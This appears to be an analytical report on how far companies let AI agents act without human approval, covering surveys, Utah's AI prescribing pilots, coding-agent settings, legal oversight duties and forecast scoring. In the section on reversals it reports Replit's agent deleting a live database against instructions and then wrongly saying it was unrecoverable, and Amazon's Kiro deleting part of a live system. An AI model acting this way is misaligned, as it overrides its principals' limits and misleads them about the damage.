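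Most of these surveys come from firms that sell related products or services. Riverbed sells software for monitoring and managing IT systems, so it benefits both when customers want autonomous IT and when they worry about controlling it. KPMG advises companies on deploying and governing AI. When its deployment figure fell in Q4 2025, it said the figure understated what was happening among leaders, but it added no similar caution when the figure more than doubled the next quarter. Pogorelec's article quotes the chief executive of Avanade, an IT consultancy, but doesn't say who paid for the Vanson Bourne survey.

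Sponsors also decide which results to publish. KPMG's figure for required human oversight rose from 28% to 45% and then 61% over the first three quarters of 2025, but its summaries of the next four survey waves don't include that figure. For Q4 2025, KPMG reported only that nearly half of companies had human-in-the-loop controls in high-risk workflows, a narrower practice. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the original figure kept rising, levelled off or fell as companies gained experience with agents.

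### Plans counted with practice

Several of the most striking results describe what executives expect. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most of the agents they use to be generally autonomous within four years, with people providing oversight. That resembles human monitoring more than full autonomy. Executives' expectations can also be quite wrong. In McKinsey's data, about twice as many respondents had predicted workforce cuts as later reported them.

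Plans can also make companies look more cautious than they are. KPMG asked about the next 6 to 12 months, so a company could count as requiring human oversight before it had hired or trained anyone to do it. In Q2 2026, 43% of KPMG's respondents named human oversight skills, such as judging when to step in, among their biggest challenges in deploying agents. Some companies may therefore have been doing little of the oversight they reported.

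Of these surveys, VentureBeat's gives the clearest figure for what companies with autonomous agents already allow. In August 2026, 32% of them let some agents make low-risk changes to live systems without human review. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 24% to 40%, and the self-selected sample adds further uncertainty.

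## Named deployments and the legal duties that limit them

Named deployments can show how a particular organisation loosened or tightened its control over an agent, which surveys can't do when they don't follow one agent over time, and they rarely do. Utah's trials of AI prescribing are among the best documented, because the state and the companies agreed beforehand when doctors would stop approving each decision.

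### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah let an AI system from the healthcare company Nolla Health issue first-time prescriptions for acne through an app that costs from $4.99 a month, as Bruce reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system treats only adults, doesn't cover severe acne and offers no oral medicines. It can only choose from preapproved treatments, based on facial images and structured clinical data.

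Doctors' involvement decreases over three stages. The last column of the table uses the rule of three, which puts the true error rate below about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error.

| Stage | Patients | What a physician does | Error rate still plausible after a clean stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them | 0.6% |
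| 3 | The rest of the year | Reviews a sample each week | Depends on the sample |

The 0.6% figure is based on the assumption that the physician reviews every stage 2 prescription and misses nothing. Even then, one patient in 170 could get the wrong treatment. That error rate may be acceptable for a cream a patient can stop using, but it would be a poor basis for letting an AI prescribe heart medicine.

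Only stage 1 has a human checkpoint. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, writes that the state's newest pilots could ultimately provide medications without human review. That would be true for most patients in Nolla's third stage, but the system would not be fully autonomous, because a physician would still check a sample.

A small sample would be slow to reveal a new fault. If a software update raised the error rate to 2% and the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, the chance of finding at least one bad prescription in the first week's sample would be about a third.

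The first stage is also unlikely to be free of errors if every disagreement counts as one. Nolla says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At exactly 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is less than 2%, and four disagreements would be typical. With four in 100, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be 9%. But many disagreements about acne may be matters of preference, since two competent dermatologists can choose different creams. The 96% figure doesn't show how many of the disagreements would have harmed somebody, which is the important number.

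The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months from launch. It grants relief from certain rules but states that it does not endorse the product. Nolla must follow the safety protocol it proposed. Any change needs the written agreement of all the parties, including the state's licensing division, so the company can't skip a stage on its own. Its terms of service also may not limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output.

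Another Utah pilot has a published test for moving between stages. Legion's system renews prescriptions and hands the case to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidality or mania. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy. If they agree with the AI more than 98% of the time, they review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions are sent. If agreement in that stage is above 99%, the company moves to monthly random samples.

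This is staged autonomy in the strict sense, because each step depends on measured performance, not just a count of patients. The first gate allows at most four disagreements in 250. An AI with a long-run physician disagreement rate of 3% would still pass it about 13% of the time. The second gate is harder to pass by luck. It allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000, and with nine, the highest plausible long-run rate is about 1.6%.

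### Results from an earlier pilot

Utah's first prescribing pilot began in January 2026 and has produced more data. Doctronic's system charges $4 to renew an existing prescription for any of about 190 medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Its schedule resembles Legion's, but the count of 250 starts over for each group of medicines, so a good record on asthma inhalers gives the system no autonomy with diabetes drugs.

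About three months in, physicians were still approving every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents by then. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most measurements of it for later phases. Doctronic rated the cases where its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed as minor to moderate risk at most.

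Journalists later obtained the company's figures for January to September. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. That is about 2% if they reviewed 600 renewals, or about 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its data for the state.

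The cause of the low completion rate is unclear. The system may have passed many requests to a clinician under its own rules, and patients may have abandoned others or asked for medicines it couldn't renew. Frequent disagreement from clinicians is an unlikely cause, because those who reviewed the AI's renewal recommendations mostly agreed with them, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Whatever the cause, an agent with permission to act alone may still do only a minority of the work.

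Doctors' agreement with the AI is also a weaker test than it looks, because a reviewer who sees only what the AI saw could agree with it in every case and miss the same problems. A paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, summarised by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public materials showing that Doctronic's system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. Some of the medicines, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests to be used safely.

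In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that each refill needs a new clinical judgement, since a patient may have developed side effects or started taking another drug. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was approving every renewal in the first phase. This answered the objection for patients in that phase, but not for those in later phases, when physicians no longer approve every renewal. The state continued the pilot.

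### Companies that widened autonomy

Most public accounts of companies giving agents more freedom are about coding. Anthropic described several in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. Auto mode runs an automated check on each action.

Garner Health, a US healthcare company, had relied on manually maintained lists of permitted commands before it made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through centrally managed settings. The change moved the decision about whether to allow a command from a fixed list or the user to a second model. It also replaced many personal policies with one company policy.

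At Gusto, which sells payroll software, fatigue with permission prompts was pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Auto mode adds a check for anyone who had already bypassed them, so Gusto's adoption of it doesn't show whether the company's agents ended up with more freedom overall.

Anthropic adds that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action, and takes this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But false alarms could produce the same figure. In Anthropic's earlier test on its own staff's work, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. To know whether the check was useful, Gusto would have to count how many blocked actions were dangerous.

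Two other customers moved human review from single commands to the finished result. A team at Adobe uses agents to build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight, and people review the agents' code in the morning.

All four accounts come from a vendor announcement meant to persuade other customers to accept the same setting. None gives the number of incidents before and after the change.

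### Organisations that pulled back

In the best-known reversals of 2025 and 2026, one vendor cut its agent's access, one company restored a human checkpoint, and another rehired people while its agent continued to take on more work.

| Organisation | Before | Trigger | After | Did autonomy return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The coding agent could change a customer's live database without approval | It deleted the database in July 2025 | Separate databases for development and live use, and a mode for planning only | Yes, in longer unattended runs |
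| Amazon | An engineer's AI tool could change a live system without a second person's approval | A 13-hour disruption in December 2025 | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems | Unknown |
| Klarna | An AI assistant handled about two-thirds of customer service chats | Lower service quality, acknowledged in May 2025 | More human staff for customers who want a person | The assistant's workload kept growing |

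Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from plain-English instructions. Jason Lemkin, an investor testing it, had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development work from live data.

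Lemkin's instruction was only text in a conversation, with nothing outside the agent to enforce it. Replit then added a barrier that works even when the agent ignores instructions. Two months later, it released a new version that it said could work unattended for up to 200 minutes. Replit had restricted what the agent could reach but let it run for longer, so the product supports forecasts of both tighter limits and wider autonomy.

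In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's Kiro coding tool had decided to delete and recreate part of a live system. This disrupted a service that customers in one Chinese region use to track their costs. Amazon blamed user error, saying that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. If so, the fault lay in the access controls, and a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. The remedy was still a human checkpoint, which is the clearest reduction in autonomy among the three cases.

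Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the weakest example of a retreat, though commentators often cite it. In 2024, it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. The following year, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had put too much weight on cost, and it began recruiting people again. By late 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Customers could reach a person more easily, but the assistant lost no permissions. Presumably Amazon would count toward the 40% of enterprises that Gartner forecasts will demote or decommission agents, and Klarna would not.

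### What the law requires

The law requires some checkpoints, but the legal rules are narrower than many companies' own policies and rarely require a person to approve every action.

| Rule | Status | What it covers | Least human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk AI systems | People can understand, override and stop the system |
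| GDPR, Article 22 | Law since May 2018 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A person takes a real part in the decision or, under some exceptions, reconsiders it on request |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Guidance since January 2026 | Any organisation that deploys agents | None by law; it recommends approval at important steps |

#### The EU AI Act

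Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

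These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They are now due to apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. An online shop's refund agent would normally fall outside both groups.

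Human monitoring can satisfy Article 14 because the article requires the ability to intervene and lets the measures vary with the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. It sets a fixed checkpoint only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

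The article also requires overseers to be aware of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent this bias, so awareness may not help much, and a company could meet the requirement and still have reviewers who catch few errors.

#### The GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application, whereas the refusal of a $40 refund would rarely have a significant enough effect to qualify.

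Having an employee click "approve" doesn't exempt a company from the rule. European data protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank employee who nearly always follows an agent's recommendation might not count as enough human involvement.

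The exceptions are wide, however. A company may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result, but only after the agent has decided, and a human steps in only if the person asks.

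#### Singapore

Singapore's framework, from the regulator IMDA, comes closer than either European law to prescribing checkpoints for agents. It suggests that companies require a person's approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data, and that they regularly audit whether the oversight works. The framework is voluntary, so ignoring it is not itself illegal, but Singapore's laws still apply to whatever the agent does.

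### Why a legal checkpoint reveals little about trust

Suppose two banks use agents to assess loans, and the law requires an officer to make each final decision. One bank has found that its agent makes fewer mistakes than its officers and would let it decide alone if the law allowed it. The other thinks its agent is unreliable. Both would report in a survey that a person approves every loan.

State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, as the Associated Press explains in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. The waiver gave Doctronic's system a legal path to working without a doctor's approval, though the system was no more accurate than before. That path may not be secure, because a state can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke,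 a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device and need federal review.

A company's choices are better evidence of how much it trusts AI when the law doesn't dictate them. If no law requires the retail bank in Bosch and colleagues' study to keep a person in the loop for every AI system, the bank's policy of doing so reflects its own caution. A company that drops a checkpoint soon after the law allows it probably wanted to do so earlier.

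The timing of the EU's rules could also mislead researchers. If more European companies report human oversight in early 2028 than in 2027, they may be complying with Article 14 rather than losing confidence in their agents. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to ask companies why they keep each checkpoint, or compare high-risk uses with similar ones that the Act doesn't cover.

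### What case reports leave out

Vendors choose which customers to feature, and they have little reason to feature one whose agent deleted a database. In its August announcement, Anthropic also described three harmful actions that auto mode had stopped inside the company, including an attempt to shut down processes on about two thousand computing units. It gave no examples of harmful actions there that auto mode had failed to stop, though its own tests show that auto mode misses some.

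Failures, by contrast, become public through customers and journalists. Lemkin posted about the lost database, and journalists uncovered the disruption at Amazon. When a company lowers its refund agent's limit from $500 to $50, no angry customer with a large following posts about it, and the company has no reason to issue a press release. Routine reductions in autonomy like this are probably the most common kind, but the public rarely learns of them.

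For example, suppose 1,000 companies let agents act without approval and 50 of them have a serious failure. A vendor publishes four success stories, and the press reports three of the failures. Someone who counted the published cases would put the failure rate at 43%, when it is actually 5%. The same seven cases could have been published if 500 of the companies had had a serious failure.

Case reports also tend to lack a comparison with human performance. Nobody measured how many disputed renewals physicians working alone would have made, so it is unclear whether Doctronic's 13 is high or low. Replit's customers likewise have no figure for how often human developers delete live databases.

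Selective publication is less of a problem with Utah's pilots, because companies must report their results whatever they are. Legion must send the state monthly figures on accepted and denied renewals, agreement with physicians, complaints and adverse outcomes, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic also reports monthly, so journalists could find out that its AI had completed only about a quarter of requests.

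## How to turn a forecast into a question that data can settle

Utah can decide whether Legion's system may move to its next stage because the state fixed the number of cases and the required agreement rate in advance. A forecast similarly needs resolution criteria, a written rule for deciding, from named data on a named date, whether it came true. Gartner published none with its forecasts about demoted agents and autonomous decisions, so two people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether Gartner was right.

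### What counts as a demotion

Gartner's *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026) gives two versions of the forecast. In the headline, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of "governance failures". The text narrows the cause to gaps that companies identify "only after production incidents occur". A company that restricted its agent after finding a gap in a routine audit would count under the headline but not under the text.

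A demotion could mean any move to a lower level on Gartner's four-level autonomy scale. That definition would leave out a shop's decision to cut its refund agent's limit from $500 to $50, because the agent still acts alone within guardrails. "Decommission" needs a definition too, because a company that replaces an old agent with a better one has decommissioned the old one without losing any trust in agents.

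"Enterprise" could mean any business or only a large one. Gartner's 2025 survey of IT managers covered organisations with at least 250 employees, while KPMG's US survey covers only those with at least $1 billion in revenue. The choice of definition can double a result. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a UK government survey of 3,500 businesses in early 2025, 36% of large businesses used AI, compared with 14% of the smallest.

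Many enterprises also have no autonomous agent to demote. The next table shows how much this matters for an invented population of 1,000 enterprises, 300 of which run autonomous agents.

| What the enterprise did | Number | Share of all 1,000 | Share of the 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demoted or shut down an agent for any reason | 150 | 15% | 50% |
| Did so after an incident | 90 | 9% | 30% |
| Did so after an incident exposed a gap it hadn't known about | 60 | 6% | 20% |

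The forecast comes true on one of the six readings. Gartner's text refers to 40% of enterprises, so on a literal reading the forecast could come true only if at least 40% of all enterprises had autonomous agents.

The result could depend on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. If 3% of the enterprises that hadn't yet demoted an agent did so each month after Gartner's announcement in late May 2026, about 19% would have done so by the start of 2027 and 44% by the end. Gartner also doesn't say whether demotions before the announcement count.

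### What counts as a decision

Gartner also forecasts that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028. That percentage depends on what counts as one decision. To settle a refund claim, for example, an agent has to judge whether the claim is genuine, choose the policy that applies, set the amount and release the money. If each step counts as a decision and a supervisor approves only the release, the agent made 75% of the decisions alone. If the whole claim counts as one decision, the agent made none alone.

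The starting point is also unclear. Gartner puts the share in 2024 at 0%, but companies were automating decisions long before that. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. Gartner's 0% makes sense only if "agentic AI" excludes older systems, such as a fraud model that declines card payments. In that case, a bank that replaced its fraud model with an agent would raise the share, even though software was already making those decisions.

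The hardest problem is finding the total, because nobody records how many decisions people make at work, such as which email to answer first or which supplier to phone. A researcher therefore has to choose decisions that companies already count, like refund claims, IT tickets or code changes. Data could settle the question "Will agents close 15% of IT tickets without a person's approval?", though it is much narrower than Gartner's.

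### Four possible measures

| Measure | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that run without prior human approval | Companies, and the vendors whose software runs the agents | An approval that nobody read still counts as an approval |
| Number of steps between human interventions | The same companies and vendors | A better agent may need fewer steps for the same job |
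| Share of firms that ban autonomous decisions in listed uses | Executives, who report it in surveys | A ban may exist only on paper |
| Demotions per year | Companies, in their records of changed settings | The number grows with the number of agents |

The share of actions agents take without prior approval is closest to what "autonomy level" means, because it measures permission directly. Some companies may already be able to calculate it. In KPMG's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 70% of large US companies used real-time dashboards to monitor their AI's performance. But few companies have a reason to publish this share, and vendors' logs can miss approvals given in a customer's own software.

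The number of steps an agent takes between interventions is a less precise measure of autonomy than it seems. An agent might take 30 steps to repair a broken connection and ask an engineer once. If a newer model made the same repair in 10 steps and also asked once, the measure would fall by two-thirds even though the agent had the same freedom. The measure would rise if the engineer intervened less often because they had stopped paying attention.

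KPMG asks whether companies have defined high-risk scenarios in which AI may not decide alone, but lets each company choose the scenarios. A bank that bans autonomous lending decisions and a bank that bans only autonomous trading would both count towards KPMG's 49%. A better survey would ask about each named use separately. It would also need to distinguish a ban from a lack of interest, since a company that doesn't lend has no need to ban an agent from making loans.

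A forecast about demotions should use a rate rather than a total. A company with 200 agents that demotes 20 of them in a year has a demotion rate of 10%. If it has 1,000 agents the next year and demotes 50, the rate falls to 5% even though the total has more than doubled. Even the rate can mislead, because a company that never lets an agent act alone will never have to demote one, so it will have the same rate of zero as a company whose agents all performed well.

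### Counting by firm or by action

Suppose nine firms each run 100 agent actions a day, and people review every action. A tenth firm runs 10,000 actions a day, 9,000 of them without review.

| What a researcher counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms where most actions are unreviewed | 10% |
| Average of the ten firms' unreviewed shares | 9% |
| Unreviewed share at the median firm | 0% |
| Unreviewed share of all 10,900 actions | 83% |

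Forecasters could cite the first three figures as evidence that human review will continue, or the last figure as evidence that it will disappear. Counting firms suits a question about what companies typically decide, while counting actions suits one about how much work goes unchecked. But the answer from counting actions can depend on a single firm. If the tenth firm restored review after an incident, the share of unreviewed actions would fall from 83% to zero, even though the other nine firms changed nothing. The published share would also fall to zero if the tenth firm only stopped sharing its data.

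Official figures on AI use have the same problem. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on US Census Bureau data, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms were more likely to use AI. The weighted figure is the share of workers employed by firms that used AI, including workers who didn't use it themselves.

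The unit can also change unnoticed between surveys. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 2% of firms in the latest Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed agents with broad autonomy. The 2024 edition also gave 2% for full autonomy, but that was a share of AI use cases, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 2024 report is itself inconsistent about the unit, because its text refers to use cases while the label on the accompanying chart refers to firms.

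The unreviewed share can also change when it is measured in money. If a refund agent pays 900 claims of $20 on its own and a person approves 100 claims of $900, 90% of the refunds are unreviewed but only 17% of the money is.

### How meanings drift

Suppose somebody forecasts that most companies will still have human checkpoints on changes to live systems in 2028. One company then installs an automated check that examines 1,000 changes a day, approves 980 and sends 20 to an engineer. The company still has a human checkpoint, but 98% of the changes take effect without a person's approval, so it could be counted for or against the forecast. The question's author can remove this ambiguity by counting an action as human-approved only if a person approved that particular action before it took effect, and by setting the share of actions that must be human-approved for a company to count.

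A vendor can also change the usage figures by changing the default setting. For example, a vendor might have 1,000 business customers with manual approval as the default, and 200 of them switch to an automated check. If the vendor then makes the check the default and another 100 customers switch back to manual approval, use of the check rises from 20% to 90%. But only 300 customers ever chose a setting, and the other 700 kept whatever default the vendor gave them.

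A better test of what companies want is the share of administrators who restore manual approval after such a change. To make the test fair, the vendor should:

- include only organisations whose default actually changed, and leave out those that had already chosen a setting
- check that an administrator received notice of the change
- count how many had made manual approval the default again after 90 days
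- report the result by company size, because a large bank is more likely than a five-person firm to have someone who reviews settings

A high share would be strong evidence that companies want to keep human checkpoints, because restoring them takes effort. A low share would be weaker evidence that they don't, because some administrators may never have thought about the new default. The vendor could account for this by comparing the result with how many customers chose the automated check while it was still optional. Anthropic could make this comparison for Claude Code, because Enterprise customers had to opt in to auto mode before it became their default. The vendor should also ask administrators why they restored manual approval, since some may have done so because the automated check wrongly blocked too much work.

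Survey questions also change. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). TechInformed reports that this almost doubled the share of firms that said they used AI. A forecast that AI use would double within a year could therefore have come true because the question changed. According to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, an economist at the bureau opposed the change because it would break the record of growth from 2023 to 2025. Ramp supported it because the old wording missed uses such as hiring and accounting. Both points are reasonable, and surveys usually address them by asking each version to half the sample for one or two waves. This shows how much of the jump comes from the wording.

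### Cross-sections, panels and logs

Most surveys of AI use are repeated cross-sections, in which different respondents answer the same question in each wave. They can show how common a practice is at each date, but not which companies changed. If 30% of firms let agents act without approval in both 2026 and 2027, it may be that no firm changed its policy, or that 10% demoted their agents while another 10% promoted theirs. Gartner's demotion forecast would do badly in the first case and much better in the second, but a cross-section of current practice would show the same 30% in both.

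A panel goes back to the same firms, so it can count demotions directly. It also measures net change more precisely, because firms that stay the same add no random error. If a share *u* of firms widens autonomy between two waves, a share *d* narrows it and *n* firms answer both times, the standard error of the net change is

√((*u* + *d* − (*u* − *d*)²) / *n*)

If 5% of 200 firms widen autonomy and 10% narrow it, the 95% margin of error on the net change is about 5 percentage points. This is roughly half the margin for a comparison of two separate samples of 200 firms with shares near 50%.

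A company whose agent caused an expensive failure may stop answering a panel survey, and the data will then miss the agent's demotion. New companies are also missing unless the researchers keep adding them. The person who answers may change from one wave to the next, and a security chief might describe the same agent differently from a sales director. For less money, researchers could instead run a single cross-sectional survey that asks each firm whether it has lowered any agent's autonomy in the past 12 months, but this depends on the respondent remembering.

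Usage logs don't depend on memory, and they can show the exact day a setting changed, but they seldom show why. Each vendor's logs also cover only its own customers. If a company shut down an agent on one platform and rebuilt it on another, the first vendor's log would show a decommissioning and the second's a new deployment. Vendors also decide what to publish, though an outside auditor with access to the logs could remove some of that discretion.

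### What official surveys ask

Official business surveys have large samples, published questionnaires and no product to sell. The largest of them barely mention agents.

| Survey | Does it ask about AI agents? | Does it ask about human approval or checking? |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, Business Trends and Outlook Survey | No, apart from "virtual agents" as an example of AI | No |
| UK Office for National Statistics (ONS), June 2026 | No | No |
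| UK government research on AI adoption, 2025 | Yes | Yes, but for all AI together |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | Yes, by degree of autonomy | Partly, through its autonomy categories |

The questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) has included "virtual agents" in its definition of AI since October 2023, when many businesses would have taken the phrase to mean chatbots. The question closest to measuring autonomy asks whether AI performed a task that an employee used to do, supplemented an employee's task or introduced a new one. A shop could choose the first answer whether its agent pays refunds on its own or waits for approval.

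The Census Bureau's expanded business survey would be a good place to add a question about approval. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, each of which reports every 12 weeks for a year. The bureau could therefore see whether a business changes its approval policy during that year. The large sample would also help, because few businesses run agents yet. The bureau plans to move three AI questions into the core survey, but they cover generative AI and employment, not agents.

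In the UK, ONS (2026) gives businesses a list of AI technologies that includes autonomous vehicles, robotics and text generation. A firm that uses an AI agent to handle refunds would have to choose text generation or "other".

DSIT, then the UK's science and technology department, did ask about "agentic AI", and 7% of businesses that used AI said they had it. That was only 59 businesses, so any further question asked only of them would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Few people in follow-up interviews knew the term, which also casts doubt on the 7%. The survey found that 84% of businesses using AI applied at least some human input or checking to its outputs or decisions, and 2% applied none. But most of these businesses were using AI to generate text, and rereading an email before sending it is very different from approving an agent's payments.

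The government repeated the research in early 2026 with 3,503 businesses (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). Saxton (2026), in *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't*, gives the new share that checked outputs as 81%. The three-point fall could be chance, because the margin of error would be more than three points even if the number of AI users in the sample had doubled to 1,400.

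The fall could also be real even if no business became less careful. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that AI use rose from 16% to 32% of businesses between the two waves. About half of the users in 2026 were therefore probably new. If the checking rate were still 84% among existing users and 78% among new ones, the average would be 81%. A panel survey, which follows the same businesses over time, could separate the two groups.

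Only the Bank of England and FCA survey sorts agents by autonomy. Of the 105 firms that completed the full version in 2026, 80% had agents that supported people's decisions, 46% had agents that carried out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", which need a person's approval for some actions. The categories overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) points out that the survey is voluntary, and DIGIT reports the regulators' warning that changes in respondents and scope limit comparisons with earlier editions.

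### A complete question

No official survey counts demotions, and none could measure 15% of all work decisions. The Bank of England and FCA survey can, however, settle a question about whether companies are moving towards full autonomy. Its last two editions came out in November 2024 and October 2026, so another in 2028 is likely. A complete question might be:

*Will at least 10% of UK financial firms in the 2028 survey report that they have deployed broadly autonomous AI agents?*

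| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Source | The successor to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), with answers collected during 2028 |
| Date | The regulators must publish the report by March 31, 2029 |
| Who counts | Firms that complete the questions on AI agents, each counted once whatever its size |
| What counts | Agents in use that can initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement; plans don't count |
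| Threshold | "Yes" if the published share is 10% or more, as the report rounds it; otherwise "no" |
| If the report omits the figure | The person resolving the question asks the regulators and accepts a written answer until April 30, 2029 |
| Fallback | The question is void if there is no report or answer by the deadline, if fewer than 50 firms respond, if the regulators count use cases instead of firms, or if they merge this category with another |

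The 10% threshold is well above the 2026 result of 2%. In a sample of 105 firms, 2% is two firms and 10% is eleven. If both editions were random samples of that size, the margin of error for the change would be about 6 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a rise of 8 points. A 4% threshold would be much worse, because two or three unusual respondents could decide the answer.

Voiding the question is better than settling it with a different survey, which could turn a clear "no" into a "yes". CIO Dive reports a Cloud Security Alliance finding that 93% of financial firms with agents give them autonomy. The UK survey's 2% is for "broad" autonomy among all 105 firms, so both figures could be accurate.

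Whoever writes the question should test it on old data and awkward cases before anyone makes a forecast. On the 2026 results, the question resolves "no". It would have resolved "yes", with 46%, if the category had been agents that carry out actions within predefined rules. An awkward case would be a bank whose agent acts alone but whose automated check sends one action in fifty to a person. Each bank chooses its own category, so two banks with identical agents could answer differently. The regulators could reduce this problem by including worked examples in the questionnaire.

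The question also gives equal weight to agents that rearrange meetings and agents that move money. A second question could cover the most sensitive uses in the survey: executing trades, initiating payments and approving customer outcomes. In 2026, no more than 9% of firms used agents for any of these or planned to within a year. If broad autonomy passed 10% by 2028 while these uses stayed rare, firms would be widening autonomy mainly where mistakes do less harm.

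## How to score the forecasts, and those that have come due

Suppose two people forecast the question about UK financial firms, which asks whether at least 10% of them will report broadly autonomous agents in 2028. One puts the probability at 80% and the other at 40%. A common way to compare them is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It squares the difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

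(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better.

| Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

People get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by giving the probability they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% and says so can expect an average score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Saying 100% instead would raise it to 0.30, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25.

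Scores have to be averaged over many questions to separate skill from luck, because one question can't show who is the better forecaster. If an event had a 40% chance of happening, someone who said 80% would still have a 40% chance of scoring better than someone who said 40%.

Gartner's four forecasts about autonomy cannot be given Brier scores because Gartner did not attach probabilities to them. The 40% in the forecast about demotions is a share of enterprises, and Gartner's analysts could have been 55% or 95% sure that the forecast would come true.

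### Forecasts that are a single number

If a forecaster says that agents will make 15% of work decisions by 2028 and the true figure is 12%, we can't tell whether missing by 3 points is a bad result. The forecaster might have been sure of being within one point, or might have thought anything from 5% to 40% was possible. Gartner actually said "at least 15%", which is no easier to score, because an outcome of 90% would make the forecast true and 14% would make it false, even though 14% is much closer to 15%.

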